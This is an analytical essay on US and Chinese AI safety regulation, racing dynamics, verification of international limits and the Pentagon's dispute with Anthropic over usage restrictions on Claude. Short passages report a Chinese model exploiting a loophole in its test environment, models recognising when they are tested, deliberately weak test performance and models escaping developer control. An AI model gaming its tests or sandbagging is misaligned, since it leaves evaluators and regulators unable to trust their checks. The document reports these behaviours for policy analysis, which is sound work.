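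The verification organisations risk losing their licences if they are too lenient. The Commerce Department must revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation verified turn out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. An ordinary auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework is not judged on whether the precautions were acceptable.

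A developer's precautions are "acceptable" here if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test is close to the calculation Shavell wants injurers to make for society as a whole, and it covers harm to third parties. But it compares releasing a model with never releasing it, and leaves out the option of waiting.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in expected harm if released now. Waiting six months would reduce the benefits to $9 billion and the expected harm to $2 billion. The net benefit would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, so waiting would be better for society. The developer could still release the model immediately and pass the test, because the benefits would exceed the expected harm.

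According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, so a court might have to decide whether the catastrophe itself must be close or only the danger of one.

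Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, so a 180-day breach could cost $180 million, roughly what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, but a wilful violation would also be a crime.

Trahan's office says the bill's preemption clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The clause would exempt protections for minors and generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence law.

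#### The Senate draft

The Senate draft would create a "duty of care", according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable precautions. A developer would then have to justify its precautions before an accident, whereas in a negligence suit the victim has to show afterwards that they were inadequate.

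The power to block a release would be the strongest tool in the draft, but negotiators had not settled its scope or who would run the safety tests. They had published no text by mid-September. A developer whose release was blocked could still train the model and use it internally, unless the final bill covered those activities too.

#### Anthropic's draft

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that imposes similar duties but gives the government less power to intervene. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

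The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model first and justify the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model may stay in use until the court decides. If a dangerous model can do its damage within days, that difference matters more than the lists of duties. Anthropic's preference suits its own interests, but it isn't unreasonable, because a judge would better protect a company from an official who wanted to punish it for political reasons.

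### The position in December

No federal law of this kind had passed by early December 2026, and the House bill was changing. An earlier draft, published in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

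On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive. Illinois could then keep any audit requirement stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text.

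The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, says that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. His group estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that comes from its assumption that AI adoption would speed up. The case for preemption is stronger for the many state laws on chatbots and AI products than for those on frontier AI, which are nearly uniform and mostly exempt small companies.

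Democrats will need Republican votes because they will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats have, and 290 representatives, 31 more than they have. Preemption is the main concession Democrats can offer for Republican votes, and Trahan's new version offers less of it.

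Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Their bill would slow a race far more than any of the three proposals in the table, but the China argument is also strongest against it. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards enforced by fines. AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas to adopt or whether to override state laws.

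### China as a test

China is a useful test of whether a country can race and regulate at once, because its government wants to catch up with the United States and already regulates AI before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies usually wait for the regulator's approval before they launch, whereas no American law requires a company to get approval before releasing a chatbot.

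These rules are binding, but they deal mostly with content. AI services must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and protect personal information, and they must not produce material that incites people to overthrow the state. The rules do not apply to research or to systems not offered to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a model that might escape its control, and use it internally, without filing anything under these rules.

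In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, the Chinese government warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether this could exceed human control, according to Thorbecke in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* But the framework is a policy document that sets no penalty for developers who train a dangerous model.

| | Content and public order | Catastrophic risk |
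|---|---|---|
| Binding | Security assessment and filing before public release | Little that is specific to frontier models |
| Guidance | Standards and government frameworks | Framework 3.0, including warnings about loss of control |

China shows that a country can impose duties on AI developers before release and still compete in the race. Its developers have produced nearly 1,000 large language models despite the filing rules, and the best are only months behind US models. But China mostly lacks rules against catastrophic risk, so a race could still discourage rules of that kind.

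The pattern makes sense if governments regulate the harms they fear. Political unrest threatens the Communist Party directly, so the party accepts some delay to prevent it. A catastrophe might seem too remote to justify the same delay. President Xi Jinping told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", and Thorbecke thinks Xi's interest in order gives him a reason to cooperate. If Chinese AI agents start breaking into Chinese systems, the party may come to see loss of control as an ordinary threat to public order.

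#### Speeding up to feel the risks

Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the dangers Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

Xu's remark parallels Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which there is no danger until capability passes a threshold, so firms well below it have no reason to hold back. But nobody knows where the threshold is, and Chinese developers may be closer to it than Xu implied. An American security company says Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during cybersecurity testing, and a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder warns that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. Detailed incident reports from American companies would let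 Chinese developers learn about the risks without having to reproduce them first.

Some Chinese developers are already responding. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up a team to study the safety risks of more capable AI. Xu speaks for one company, and his remark is not evidence that China's government wants developers to seek out danger.

### How long a lead lasts

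Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, question whether there is a race to win. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but AI has no similar endpoint. A country that gets ahead has to stay ahead, and its knowledge leaks to rivals. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but the release showed rivals that the approach could succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with its own reasoning model four months later.

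Companies also copy one another by training a model on a competitor's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Leaks reduce the value of racing, and they also reduce the cost of slowing down. Suppose a share φ of Chinese progress depends on following the American frontier. If a US rule delays that frontier by D months, the American lead shrinks by about

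(1 − φ) · D.

If φ is 0.5, a two-month delay shortens the US lead by one month. If Chinese developers only copied (φ = 1), they would also be delayed by two months and the lead would stay the same. If they made all their discoveries independently (φ = 0), the lead would shrink by the full two months. Nobody has measured φ, but o1 and the distillation campaigns suggest that it is well above zero.

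A few producers have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson, who mention both examples, argue that these leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how that are hard to copy, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people changing jobs. But frontier AI also needs enormous numbers of chips, so part of the American lead may be harder to copy than the methods.

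Even a short lead can be valuable. A country whose models find software flaws four months before a rival's do can fix those flaws in its power grid and banks first. If AI systems become able to improve themselves, a small lead might also grow. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. They concede that exponential growth from self-improvement could create a lasting advantage, which nobody can yet rule out.

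A lead also gives the leading country time to be careful. In the two-team race, the stronger team can choose a safety level equal to its lead without losing. Export controls could therefore complement safety rules. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, and if the ban lengthened the American lead, a rule that delayed American developers by two months would be easier to accept. However, the lead doesn't improve safety if American developers use all of it trying to get ahead of each other.

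I think the critique succeeds against the China argument as politicians have mostly used it. A lead of a few months is a poor reason to reject audits and incident reports that delay developers by a few days. The critique is less convincing as an argument for a long unilateral pause, which could use up the whole lead. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create one, because each government sees the other's investment as a threat and responds in kind.

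### Rules that suit incumbents

Large American developers have a commercial reason to warn about cheap Chinese models. The rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as such models undercut American ones on price. She believes the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial worries. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting them form a "safety cartel".

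Anyone can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and publish the altered version, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company's warning about these risks can therefore be true even if the company profits from it.

The three federal proposals do little to exclude small competitors. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, and Anthropic's draft covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Anthropic's draft serves the company's interests more clearly by sparing it stricter state laws and an official who could stop a model without going to court first. A ban on Chinese or open-weight models would help incumbents much more, because it would remove their cheapest competition whether or not a particular model was dangerous.

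### What two governments would have to verify

A rule that bound both countries would answer the China argument, since neither would have to slow down first. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Axios reported that their governments also agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. Neither agreement limits what developers may build.

An incident channel works only if the other side answers. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried an existing crisis line, but the Chinese side declined the call. Such a channel is also used only after something has gone wrong. Thorbecke suggests that companies and researchers should also exchange information directly, because regulators may not keep up with the technology.

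A binding limit would require each government to check the other's compliance, and some limits are much easier to check than others:

| Common rule | What inspectors would need to see | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | The released model and its test results | Use a more dangerous model internally |
| A cap on computing power per training run | Chips, data centres and what they are running | Hide chips, rent them abroad or split up a run |
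| A limit on the pace of capability | Unreleased models and the research behind them | Develop in secret, or make a model perform badly in tests |

The rules that are easiest to verify do the least to slow a race. Either country can test an AI model that the other has released, but much of the danger described in models of the race comes from work inside the laboratories. A cap on computing power would also become less effective over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable AI models with less computation.

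Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheater gains a lead equal to half the time it races undetected. A country that raced in secret for a year would gain six months, more than the gap Mozilla estimated. If inspectors caught the country within two months, it would gain at most one month.

Even tracking chips has proved difficult. American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce Department restricted exports to it only in November 2026. Chinese developers can also rent computing power in other countries, so a count of every chip in China would still miss some of the computing power available to them. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which could help, but a chip's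 location does not show what it is being used to train.

To let inspectors check how much computing power a training run used, the United States would have to admit them to data centres that hold the most valuable models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China would have to do the same for its own companies. Inspectors with that access could also steal what they saw, so they would need a way to confirm the amount of computing power without learning the methods behind the training run.

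## Military demand and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Inspectors in American data centres might also learn what the US armed forces use, because the leading developers sell their models to the military as well as to businesses. Governments regulate the race between these companies, but they also want to use the models it produces.

### How a military race differs

In a military race, the same state can be customer, competitor and regulator, roles that usually belong to different parties in a commercial race. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI from American developers to stay ahead of foreign armed forces, and the same government decides how careful those developers must be. An official who would otherwise delay a dangerous model may want the military to have it before an enemy does.

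Military secrecy hides both risks and precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation becomes harder when a rival can build a lead in secret. Armed forces also have a reason to conceal their safeguards, because an enemy could exploit knowing which orders a weapon would refuse. Each side may then assume the other has no safeguards.

Defeat may also seem worse than an accident. In the earlier race between two teams that did not know their capabilities, losing was no worse than a disaster, and the probability of disaster was 50%. Suppose a government instead values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and defeat at −0.25. If it cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, it gains d · (s + 0.25), because each extra win also avoids a defeat, but it still loses d/2 from the added risk of disaster. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.25, so the probability of disaster rises to 75%. If defeat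 is worth −0.5 or less, neither side takes any precautions.

### What Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of a military buyer wanting fewer limits than its supplier did. Most of the facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin described them as largely undisputed.

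US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. The policy governing its use came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits did not worry the Pentagon at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

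That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Sufficiently reliable models would resolve only the second objection.

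On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused, and the government responded quickly:

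- On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation. Anthropic received notices under two procurement laws the next day.

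No American company had been designated a supply chain risk before Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a cloud company with a military contract from offering Claude to anyone. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department later took a narrower position in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War.

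### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Under the terms it published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. On weapons, OpenAI therefore asked for little more than the department's rules required, while Anthropic asked for a limit that went beyond them. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work earlier in the week of OpenAI's announcement.

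Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was describing a competitor that had just taken his company's place.

A strategy Hegseth issued in January requires the clause in every contract for AI services. Like a safety law, the requirement applies to all suppliers, but it limits the precautions they can take instead of requiring more. A developer that wants military business has to be as permissive as its competitors.

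### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind this rhetoric is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's founders. If each supplier set its own rules for military use, commanders might discover a restriction in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026) stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the company keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

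The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic wanted. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. That would be unworkable during a missile attack. Anthropic says its limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

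Part of Anthropic's argument on weapons is that a developer has usually seen more of its model's failures than a buyer has. On surveillance, it argues that "lawful" is a weak standard where the law has not caught up with the technology. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, Anthropic's limits would have changed little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who could decide how Claude could be used later.

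The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining a contract term. It is also a reason for Congress to write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would bind the armed forces whichever supplier they used.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws.

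| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Also at issue | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | – |
| First decision | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
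| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Limits trained into Claude could make it fail when the military needed it |

The rulings partly address different technical risks. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Lin found that once a model was on the department's systems, the company could not alter it, shut it down, or see what users asked it. The appeals court was concerned with training before delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

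Both findings can be true. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained why this was insufficient. One possible reason is that models may recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic later told investors, but that concern applies to its competitors' models too. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the department's distrust of the company as the remaining explanation.

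Anthropic's motives did not matter to the appeals court's majority, which had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, a defence secretary could call almost any leading developer a risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

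Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

War also made the judges more deferential to the government. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer challenging a military order is therefore likely to have the least protection in wartime, when the government is most anxious to win.

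Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

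### Lost contracts and new customers

The direct contract was a minor loss, worth at most $200 million over two years, or slightly more than Anthropic earned on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The threat to its business with other customers was much more serious. More than 100 businesses contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

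Anthropic told the California court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. The forecast assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but the court suspended the broadest ones within a month. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has already cost it billions. Both estimates are Anthropic's own, but the government offered no evidence against the forecast. A loss of $3 billion would be about 6% of the roughly $50 billion Anthropic was on course to earn in 2026.

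Many consumers took Anthropic's side. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, TechCrunch reported. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Users were rewarding a developer for limits that mostly protected other people, although customers are usually expected to give little weight to harm to bystanders.

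It is unclear how much money this brought in. Daily uninstalls are normally low, and people who deleted a free app were not necessarily paying for it. By the third quarter, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI's newer and cheaper models. The dispute did not stop it from holding a record share sale in November. Anthropic could afford to keep its two limits, but a smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in.

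The government still wanted Claude too. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notices, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. A developer with an unusually capable model can resist a military buyer more easily, which gives even a cautious company another reason to stay at the frontier.

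### Speed and human judgment in US policy

Hegseth's January strategy tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. It aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A section on responsible AI promises "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Whether moving slowly is riskier than moving fast depends on what the military uses a model for. An officer can correct mistakes in supply orders that a model drafts, so months of extra testing may do more harm than the mistakes they would prevent. But when a model helps choose targets, a mistake may kill the wrong people before anyone notices.

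The 2023 version of the department's older Directive 3000.09 is more cautious. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and weapons must pass realistic tests. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

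The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or define how much human judgment is appropriate. It excludes cyber weapons and does not cover surveillance. Because it is department policy, not a statute, a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. Anthropic's contractual limit would have stayed in force after such a change, which helps explain why both sides cared about a clause that might have made little immediate difference.

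### One model, two kinds of buyer

The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. Governments wanted to keep control of national security, and the Act's drafters also thought international law was better suited to regulating weapons.

The exclusion is simple to apply to a missile guidance system, but less so to a general-purpose model. Suppose a developer sells a model to European businesses and adapts a copy for a defence ministry. The Act still covers the commercial model, and the ministry's copy benefits from the precautions the Act requires. But if the developer removes some safeguards from that copy and supplies it only for defence, the Act does not require the developer to assess the change. If the copy escapes control during an exercise, the Act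 may not require a report, even though the commercial model could have the same fault.

Humanitarian law and national rules still apply to the army, but they do not require anyone to warn civilian users of the model. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. The bill could help with this problem in the United States, though reports that stayed classified would help the military more than the public.

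### When military competition favours safety

Armed forces also need weapons that work, and they have a strong reason to fix systems that attack their own side. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and a US aircraft, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's lawyers cited unpredictability in arguing against Claude, and two of the three appeals judges seemed receptive at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

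The earlier calculation changes if an unsafe system would lose the war, making a disaster as bad as defeat, at −0.25. Each government then gains 1.25 from a safe win compared with any other outcome, so it weighs speed against safety just as it did when losing was scored as 0. The probability of disaster falls from 75% back to 50%. Fear of defeat therefore makes a race more dangerous only if governments would rather have an accident than lose.

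Military buyers will probably care most about accidents that harm their own forces. A weapon that reliably does what its commander intends may still endanger civilians, and so may a surveillance system that works perfectly. Like commercial buyers, military buyers have good reasons to pay for reliability but weaker reasons to protect outsiders.

Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, argue that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Their argument is plausible if such limits make allies and customers trust American models, though nobody has measured the effect.

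Rivals have also agreed to limit their weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, destroying 2,692 by 1991. Each let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch the gates of a missile factory. Neither had to trust the other's promises or put itself at a disadvantage by disarming first.

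The treaty is a poor template for AI in several respects:

- Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them. A developer that deletes a model may keep a copy on a drive that fits in a pocket.
- The missiles had no civilian use, so both sides could ban the whole class. The models that interest armies also write code for businesses.
- Both governments knew what the missiles could do and what they were giving up. Neither Washington nor Beijing knows how valuable the next generation of AI will be.

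The treaty did not last, either. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise about AI when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not provide for inspections or slow AI development. This promise was easier to make because each leader already had good reason to keep that decision under human control and gave up little by agreeing.
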